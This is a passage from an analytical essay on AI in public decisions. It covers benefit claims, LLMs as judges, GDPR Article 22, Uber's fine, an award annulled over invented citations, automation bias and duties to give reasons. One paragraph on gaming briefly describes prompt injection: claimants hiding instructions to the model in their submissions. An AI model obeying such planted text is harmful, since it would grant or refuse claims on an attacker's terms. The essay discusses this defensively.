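The city would therefore have to publish which model version decided a claim and when it last changed. It could also keep a fixed set of invented claims, including one with a repaid loan, then run them and publish the results each time the city or the supplier changes anything. It would need to run each claim more than once, as the 75 refusals show.

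### How much people disagree

These comparisons mostly use human judgement as the standard, but people also apply the same rules differently. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million logged decisions from 24 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers do most of the moderating. About one in seven of these decisions came from cases where moderators' decisions conflicted. Those cases involved trolling, harassment and hate speech more often than other cases did, and formatting problems less often.

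Some of the moderators were bots, and many disputes began with a crude filter. One filter enforced a ban on transgender topics by looking for the letters "tren", and removed a comment that contained the word "entrenched". No published version of the ban could have warned the commenter. In 93 percent of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, the person restored something the bot had removed.

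The one-in-seven figure is therefore an imperfect measure of human disagreement. The bots' mistakes raise it, but cases that only one moderator looked at could not become disputes. Most of the communities were political or controversial, and all had chosen to publish their logs.

Language models performed worst on cases where people had disagreed. Llama 70B, the best of the six models that Alipour and colleagues tested, had an average F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes among humans, where guessing would score about 0.5. The researchers counted the last decision as correct, but that decision may partly reflect seniority, since moderators who reversed a colleague had served 51 days longer on average. A deployer that publishes an error rate should therefore also publish how often its own staff agree on the same cases.

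### Models as judges

Even when a rule is clear, a person may still choose not to follow it. Two experiments compared how closely models and American federal judges follow legal rules. In the first, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges had decided in an earlier study. The case materials varied in whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which was legally irrelevant, and in whether an earlier ruling supported or undermined his conviction.

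GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges were influenced by his character rather than the ruling. When the ruling supported convicting the remorseful man, GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, while the judges upheld it only about 40 percent of the time. Law students in a similar study behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges. But the earlier ruling was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. GPT-4o also read only summaries of the longest documents, which may have removed details that made the defendant sympathetic. Some newer models that read everything did respond to his character, though Gemini 3 Pro did not.

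The second experiment concerned a car accident that badly injured a passenger. Kansas capped damages for pain and similar harms at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow her the full $750,000. Wyoming courts had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the designers took to be the one where both people lived. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 chose the correct law in all 200 runs, while 61 judges did so in 52 percent of cases.

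Results varied greatly between models. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent and GPT-4o scored 90, but GPT-4.1 scored only 50. It always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Even with the same instructions, a court that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have stopped following Wyoming's rule.

The judges' 52 percent is less damning than it sounds, because they had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's test always points to the shared home state, so some of the supposed errors may have been defensible. The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, while the designers' reading of the law required it in 46 percent. They avoided it more under South Dakota's flexible test than under Wyoming's fixed rule. In 2019, after the judges had taken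 part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional.

### Strictness and judgement

Posner and Saran call following the law regardless of the consequences *formalism*. *Legal realists*, as they describe them, hold that judges also respond to morality and policy, and that this often improves the law. To a realist, a judge who stretches a vague test to compensate an injured passenger may be doing her job well. Posner and Saran lean towards realism, and argue that GPT-4o probably judged worse than the professionals because it decided like the students, and nobody would prefer students as judges. That inference is weak, because students could be worse judges overall and still be right to follow precedent.

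Discretion can also harm people. Posner and Saran describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Many judges also considered how serious the crime was. A statistical model that followed the rule strictly, predicting only the risk of flight, could have reduced jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime.

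Deciding by published rules also makes power easier to check. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a defendant who lost because he seemed unlikeable would have had nothing to rebut. If an institution wants its decision-makers to show mercy, it can write an exception into the rule or let a named official openly depart from the rule.

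Telling a model to be merciful may not work. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, the defendant's character still didn't affect its decisions, but the earlier ruling stopped affecting them. When they told it to reason as a realist, it again upheld the conviction in the version of the case where it had always done so, and gave moral arguments for its decision. Newer models may respond better, but a deployer would have to test their decisions to know.

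Most benefit claims should be decided by applying the rules strictly. The refused claimant does not need leniency, because applying the loan exception strictly would have given her the money. But GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence that it would decide her claim correctly. The car accident materials included a judge's findings of fact, so the model only had to apply the law to them, but her claim depends on what the three transfers were, which nobody has established. When a rule would produce a cruel result that the council did not foresee, someone needs the power to depart from it. Posner and Saran suggest a similar division of work, with AI deciding low-stakes disputes that rules can settle mechanically and human judges reviewing the results.

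### Whether published rules invite gaming

Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators do not want to disclose their prompts because they fear that people will get round them more easily. The same worry applies to benefits. Suppose the agent accepts a transfer as a loan repayment if the words "loan repayment" appear in the payment reference. Once the city publishes this rule, an employer paying wages off the books can type those words in the reference.

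The test itself is weak because a payment reference is poor evidence of a loan. Keeping the test secret would also hurt honest claimants, whose friends do not know to label their transfers. The city would do better to ask for a record of the original loan and to publish that requirement, since a cheat would then have to forge that record.

Keeping rules secret also works least well against the people it is meant to stop. Dai and colleagues found many of the limits of commercial chatbots just by sending them requests and recording the answers. A spammer with a hundred accounts can test a moderation system the same way, while an ordinary user may discover a rule only when one of their posts is removed. Benefit offices are better protected because they can see when someone keeps submitting altered claims.

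Language models add a risk because people can hide instructions to the model in the text they submit (prompt injection), and knowing the exact prompt could help them write those instructions. That risk may justify the private inspection that Lazar accepts for sensitive details, at least for some technical wording. The same goes for signs of fraud that only lead an officer to ask for more documents, since the claimant can still respond. But if a secret sign leads directly to refusal, the claimant loses her money under a rule she could not have known. None of these studies measured how much gaming follows when a deployer publishes its prompt, so nobody can yet say how much secrecy the risk would justify.

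### Letting the public write the rules

People can read published rules without having had any say in them. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes giving the public a say by adapting constitutional AI, a method in which Anthropic writes a set of principles, called a constitution, and trains its models to follow it. Abiri credits the method with making a model's general principles visible, but objects that a private company chose them and that individual decisions remain opaque. He would have each country's public help write a constitution for AI, and would require or strongly encourage developers to train every leading model used there on it.

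The drafting would follow an "hourglass" shape, with broad public participation at the start and end. After a public education campaign, anyone could contribute ideas through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then write the text largely in private, so that they could bargain candidly. Finally, the public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps by referendum. The proposal, which Abiri calls a thought experiment, assumes that this kind of training does what its developers claim.

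A constitution written at this level would contain little about bank transfers, so Abiri adds an AI court where people could challenge a system's conduct. Its rulings would form a public collection of precedents, which developers would use to train later models. A model could cite the precedents it had relied on, so that people could argue that their own case was different. A ruling that three equal transfers repaying a documented loan are not income would help the next claimant far more than a general principle of fairness. Retraining is slow and expensive, but a deployer could add the ruling to the model's prompt the same day.

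The city would still have to check that the decisions changed. In Chance and Chang's audit, added definitions altered the justifications more than the decisions, and precedents might do the same. Engineers would also still control the refusal threshold and the model version after a text was ratified. The city has a simpler way to begin, because its elected council already votes on the income rule. The council could also vote on the agent's prompt and refusal threshold, after seeing how the agent decides a set of test claims.

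## What counts as a human decision

Suppose the city responds to complaints about its housing agent by having a caseworker approve every refusal before the letter goes out. She sees the agent's draft and a button marked "confirm". Formally, a person now refuses the claims. Whether she actually makes the decision matters a lot in Europe, because data protection law restricts what a machine may decide alone far more than what a person may decide with a machine's help.

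### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone housing benefit has legal effects, while choosing which advert to show them usually has neither legal nor similarly significant effects.

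A deployer may still fully automate a significant decision when a contract with the person makes it necessary, when EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or when the person explicitly consents. If the deployer relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The city has no contract with its claimants, and people who need help with the rent can hardly refuse consent freely, so the city would need a law that authorises the agent.

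The word "solely" suggests that an organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee click on each result. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority took the same approach in draft guidance of March 2025. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when warranted. On this approach, *meaningful human involvement* is review by a person who has the information, time and power to decide differently from the system.

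In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the rule on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

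Under the ruling, a human's role depends on what that person contributes to the outcome, regardless of who signs the letter. The ruling does not define "strongly". If the city's caseworkers confirmed 99 of every 100 draft refusals, they might be rubber-stamping them, or the agent might nearly always be right. To tell which, a regulator would have to find out what the caseworkers do with the files.

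### Uber's deactivated drivers

In Uber's case, the Dutch authority found no human reviewers to assess. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when fraud was suspected or customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. The suspected frauds included needless detours to raise the fare. CNIL, the French regulator, gives the "complete absence of human intervention" as the reason these deactivations fell under the rule (*Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

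The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. The authority agrees that the violations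 have stopped.

The denial about permanent deactivations matters most. If employees really took those decisions, the decisions fall outside Article 22, and a court would have to examine how much the employees did. The number of drivers affects the size of the fine, not whether Uber broke the law. A chance to appeal does not help Uber much either, because it comes after the software has cut off a driver's income. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

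Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October 2026. The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4 percent. It may still be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40 percent of all announced GDPR fines by value. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

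### Allowing automation with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since reversed the presumption against full automation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, four new articles replaced Article 22 in February 2026:

- *Article 22A* defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
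- *Article 22B* keeps tight restrictions on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.
- *Article 22C* covers significant automated decisions generally. The deployer must inform the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- *Article 22D* empowers a government minister to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

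As far as these articles go, a British city could let an agent refuse a claim that nobody had read, provided the claim did not involve something like a disability and the city offered the safeguards. Uber's software could have suspended drivers on similar terms. A human has to step in only if the person affected asks, and many people may not know that they can. In the Netherlands, where people have a similar right, the Dutch authority reported in 2026 that almost two-fifths of residents were unaware of it. Article 22D also creates a risk that a minister could declare a fairly superficial check to be meaningful.

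In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which automation is allowed, and would let a deployer automate a decision even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the Commission for giving up "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

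Article 22 remains in force unchanged, and the Commission's rewrite of it looks unlikely to survive, although early drafts do not bind the negotiators. The member states' first compromise draft appears to have dropped the rewrite, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft from two European Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) concentrate on its treatment of cookies and data for training AI. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February.

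### An award built on invented cases

Arbitration law can require more of the human decision-maker than data protection law does, because the parties choose a particular person to decide. Osman, a centre in Quebec that houses adults for the public health service, and ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, went to arbitration over Osman's claim for about C$1.2 million in back payments. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award cited in his analysis did not exist. The only real authority he cited, a labour tribunal's decision, did not support his point.

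Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and Justice Martin Sheehan did so on 22 April 2026. This appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

Sheehan reasoned that parties choose an arbitrator for expertise, experience or availability, and are entitled to have that person decide. They are also entitled to that person's reasons, because having to write reasons makes a decision-maker consider the issues and lowers the risk of an arbitrary result. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects their own opinion. They may use a researcher or a translator, or try out ideas on a colleague, as long as nobody else takes over the reasoning and the writing. Sheehan inferred from the invented authorities that this arbitrator had handed over both.

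The judge did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* notes that neither drafting with AI nor citing a wrong reference will automatically void an award. A court must also consider how serious the breach was and whether it could have affected the outcome.

That second condition makes the result look odd at first, because Sheehan himself agreed with the arbitrator on the main legal question, that the 90-day notice clause was valid. He annulled the award because the invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and likely to damage the parties' confidence in the result, although one could argue that they changed nothing. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again, but Osman will have had its case considered by somebody it helped to choose. A claimant can likewise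 complain about a caseworker who confirms a correct refusal without reading the file.

The arbitrator was also unusually easy to catch. If he had used a better model that cited real, relevant cases, he would have delegated just as much but left no trace of it in the award. As models invent fewer sources, courts will need other evidence of who did the reasoning, such as earlier drafts or records of the time an arbitrator spent on the file.

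### Awards that AI drafts by design

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private arbitrations, has made AI drafting part of a standard procedure. Its "AI arbitrator" handles construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out these steps:

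| What the AI produces | Who checks it | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, evidence and legal sources | The parties, who confirm or edit them | Yes |
| Summaries of the whole case and its key issues, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator | Yes |
| Analyses of the key issues | The arbitrator, who can give the AI feedback | No |
| A proposed award | The arbitrator, who revises, finalises and issues it | Only the final version |

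The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI Arbitrator on past AAA construction awards, and experts then refined it. The AAA makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies, according to *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

The first check is useful because a builder can point out that the AI has misread an invoice before anyone relies on the mistake. The refused housing claimant had no such chance, and a summary listing "three payments of undeclared income" would have shown her what to correct. But the AI applies the contract and the law at the later steps, in documents that only the arbitrator sees. The losing party cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after ten minutes, although the AAA says its system is "not a black box".

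On Sheehan's reasoning, the parties could hardly object to AI writing the first draft, since they agreed to that procedure. They could still object if the arbitrator adopted the draft without examining it, because the AAA promised them a human decision.

The American Arbitration Association now reports "early results" from its AI arbitrator of 20 to 25 percent faster resolution and savings of at least 35 percent. It published the same figures on 13 October 2025 from "early testing", before the launch planned for that November, so they did not originally come from live disputes. The association did not say in either account how many cases the AI arbitrator has handled. The figures also measure only speed and cost. To judge the human's part, one would need to know how often arbitrators change the proposed outcome and how often they miss errors.

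### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Researchers can measure how often people miss errors by giving them some advice that the researchers know is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience gave some protection, but the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

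Doctors using a language model were less easily misled, but deliberate errors in its advice still lowered their diagnostic scores. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. One group could consult sound advice, while the other group's advice contained errors in three of the six cases. The group given flawed advice had an average score of about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the other group.

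Officials may be no more deferential to machines than to people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that warning officials not to trust computers would achieve little, but it doesn't show that they notice errors, since they might defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

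The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, whose child welfare office uses software to score families for risk. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff responded. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had reported, so they could notice a score that did not fit.

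None of these studies tested officials who review a language model's draft ruling, the kind of persuasive text that Rystrøm and colleagues warned about. The housing caseworker would know less than Allegheny's staff. The bank statements show the transfers but nothing about a loan, so she could read the whole file carefully and still confirm the mistake unless she asked the claimant.

### Whether a nominal reviewer adds anything

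Many people think only a person can answer for a decision. A caseworker can explain herself to a tribunal and lose her job for carelessness, while software can do neither. Sheehan's judgment contains a version of this view. In Wolters Kluwer's summary, a judicial decision gets its legitimacy from the decision-maker's own reasoning, which nobody else can supply afterwards.

This argument is strong for judges and arbitrators, because the parties have asked for their personal judgement. It is weaker for routine decisions by large organisations. The Dutch authority held Uber to account for deactivations that it found no individual had made. A city could likewise answer for its agent's refusals, pay compensation and dismiss the manager who approved a bad system. But the agent cannot provide a person's willingness to listen to an unexpected explanation and act on it, and a caseworker who only presses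 "confirm" does not provide it either.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the supervising the policies expect of them, and that requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. On this view, a nominal reviewer is worse than none, because the agency can blame her for mistakes she had no real chance of catching.

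Some arithmetic supports his scepticism. Let *e* be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. Review lowers the total number of errors only if

$$e \cdot c > (1 - e) \cdot r$$

The agent described earlier decides 50,000 claims and gets 98 percent right, so it makes 1,000 errors. A reviewer who checks every decision and corrects half of those errors fixes 500. If she also wrongly reverses one in a hundred of the 49,000 correct decisions, she adds 490 new errors, and the city ends up with only ten more correct decisions. Her review improves accuracy only if she is more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. For an agent that is right 99.5 percent of the time, she must be more than 199 times as likely. Checking every decision therefore becomes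 harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as systems improve.

The sum gives every error equal weight, but a tenant wrongly refused a month's benefit may lose her home, while a wrong payment costs the city some money. If caseworkers review only refusals, the worst they can do is grant a claim that should have failed. They can also concentrate on refusals that depend on something the file does not explain, such as regular transfers from a private person, and phone the claimant before deciding. A two-minute call would probably have settled the case of the three transfers.

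The city can check whether its reviewers do more than sign the drafts by slipping some with known errors into their queue and counting how many they stop. If they stop few, and the city cannot give them more time, it should admit that the agent decides. In the EU it would then need a law that permits the agent to decide, and the council would have to defend that law in public.

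## What a statement of reasons must contain

A *statement of reasons* is the notice that tells a person what an institution decided, under which rule and on which facts. The city's letter to the refused claimant gave undeclared income as the reason, without further detail. The law that covers the decision determines whether the city must also tell her about the three transfers. European and American laws contain several versions of the duty to give reasons, and some apply only if the person asks.

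| Law | Decisions it covers | When the person gets reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | On request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems | On request |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restrictions on users' content or accounts, automated or not | With the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and similar decisions, automated or not | Within 30 days, though the lender may make the applicant ask |

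A refusal of housing benefit could fall under either of the first two. National administrative law usually imposes a separate duty to give reasons, whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score showing that her credit was very good, and explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

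An Austrian court held in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself sufficiently. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce that ruling but declined because it considered that the company had now met its duty, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK went back to court in Vienna, where a court-appointed expert thought she needed the personal data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the EU court how much of this the GDPR required.

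Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The language versions variously suggest that the information must be useful, relevant, important or easy to understand, and the EU court decided that these meanings complement one another. It reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their rights to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The company therefore has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can tell which of her data it used.

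This is why handing over the algorithm is not enough. If a bank sent a refused applicant the formula from the logistic regression described earlier, she would have to work out for herself which weights had counted against her. The court also rejected a detailed description of every step, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For credit profiling, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

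That suggestion works better for scores than for disputed facts. The city could truthfully tell the housing claimant that she would have qualified with €400 less income a month, but she would still not know that it had mistaken a loan repayment for income.

The words "actually applied" matter because Dun & Bradstreet's account indicated that CK had good credit, while the operator had refused her for bad credit. The court held that the company must explain how it reached the result behind the refusal, including why that result differed from the one it had sent her. A general description of how its scores work would not be enough. Checking from outside whether an explanation describes the real process is a separate problem, and it is much harder with language models.

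CK could also demand the credit profile itself. The GDPR gives people access to their personal data so they can check it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that data a company generates about someone can count as personal data. On that reasoning, the label "undeclared income" that the housing agent attached to each transfer is arguably the claimant's personal data, so she could ask for it even if the city's explanation left it out.

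### When the supplier claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this defence, because it generally denied people access to their data where that would compromise a business secret. The EU court ruled that no country may settle the matter in advance. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see, so the company cannot use secrecy to justify telling the person nothing.

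If the housing agent's supplier claimed that its prompt was secret, a court could read the whole prompt and disclose only the line about regular transfers from private persons. But the city would rarely need to reveal anything secret to explain a refusal, because the council published the income rule and the claimant knows what is in her own bank statements.

But the procedure is slow. The EU judgment came more than five years after the 2019 ruling in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Someone who has lost her rent support cannot wait that long to learn which payments counted against her.

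### Whether Article 86 already applies

The GDPR right to an explanation may no longer apply if a caseworker seriously reviews the agent's draft before refusing a claim. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is meant to cover such cases also. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

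The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. They argue that the right extends to any use of a system's output that could materially influence the result, so a city could not avoid it by having a conscientious caseworker make the final decision. Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides the same right.

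In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. Lawyers can easily disagree about how this affected Article 86, because the answer depends on three provisions that are hard to reconcile.

Under Article 113, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, and the omnibus does not amend it. The law firm Steptoe also reads the omnibus as leaving the dates of all other obligations unchanged. Going by Article 113 alone, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

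The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Article 6, which is among the postponed provisions. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. The claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the list plainly covers her city's agent.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin in December 2027, "this Regulation" applies to its suppliers and users only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system now in use meets that description, so on a literal reading nobody yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a city that left its agent's design unchanged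 might claim to be exempt until then.

The omnibus's preamble, as published on EUR-Lex, supports a narrower reading. It describes the exemption as a way to give providers time and to let unchanged products stay on sale without new certification. It attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities. A city does not need a technical standard or a certificate to tell a claimant which payments it counted. But a preamble cannot override the wording of an article, which here favours the city. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the right may have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. Until a court settles the question, the claimant would do better to rely on the GDPR or national law.

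### Billions of notices to platform users

Users of online platforms have a clearer right under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires hosting services to give reasons for nearly every restriction they place on a user's content or account. The notice must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and must set out the facts relied on, the law or contract term that the content breached and why, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision.

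Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, object that this standard has no benchmark, so each platform decides for itself how much detail to give. But the article does require the notice to reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the available remedies, which is close to the EU court's test under the GDPR. For example, a user whose post contained a reclaimed slur would have to guess what to dispute if the notice gave only "hateful content" as the reason, but would know if it quoted the word and explained that the system had treated it as an insult.

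Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, without the content they concern. In early September 2026 the European Commission, which runs the database, counted 3.8 billion statements over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Each entry records whether software made the decision fully, partly or not at all. A few marketplaces account for most of the entries, so the overall share of automated decisions mostly reflects product listings. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a website that regroups the official data. To learn how often software removes people's posts, one would have to look at each social network separately.

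The reasons in the database tend to be generic. Studies that Ranucci and colleagues review found that the written explanations are frequently formulaic, that platforms seldom fill in the optional fields for extra detail, and that nearly half of the platforms in one analysis gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. Ranucci and colleagues also report an earlier estimate that more than 99.8 percent of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. That figure alone does not show that the reasons are vague, since a platform can cite its own terms precisely.

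Platforms have an obvious reason to write as little as they can, but Ranucci and colleagues think the official form is also partly to blame. A platform must choose one of 17 categories for each decision. Fourteen of these name a kind of harmful or illegal content, such as scams or violence, so a rule that sellers must verify their identity doesn't fit naturally into any of them. Another category is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with other categories. Because any breach of a platform's rules is also a breach of its terms, a platform can always truthfully choose this category.

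To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4.1 match 447 policy documents from 31 large services to the official categories. The catch-all received 21.4 percent of the matches, more than any other category, even though the model had no legal risk to avoid. This evidence is weak because, in a sample checked by a single human reader, only 30 percent of the model's matches agreed with the reader's, and the model did particularly badly on the catch-all. The overlap in the published list is more convincing because anyone can check it there. Ranucci and colleagues would require platforms to record what kind of rule they enforced and to complete some of the fields that are now optional.

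These findings apply more to the database than to the notices users receive. A user knows which of her posts was removed, but a researcher sees a database entry that omits the post. Vague entries therefore harm public oversight most, because nobody can tell from them whether a platform applies its rules consistently.

### Refused credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires those reasons to be specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't merely tell an applicant that she failed its internal standards or scored too low. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, and if it relied on a scoring system, they must come from the factors it scored.

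The duty is otherwise modest. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly. A similar housing notice could read "income not declared". It would be specific by the commentary's standard and accurate about the factor used, but the claimant would still not know about the transfers.

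The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer credit, told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that they may not tick the nearest item on the sample form if it does not reflect the real reason. New leadership at the agency can withdraw guidance like this, but only Congress can remove the duty to give specific reasons, because it is in the Act.

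### Explanations that are lawful but no use

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, fears that Article 86 will become "a purely formal obligation". Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that without official guidelines, people may receive explanations that do not let them recognise a breach of their rights or act on it. For example, a deployer could describe its model's design, list the types of data it processes, and consider its duty done.

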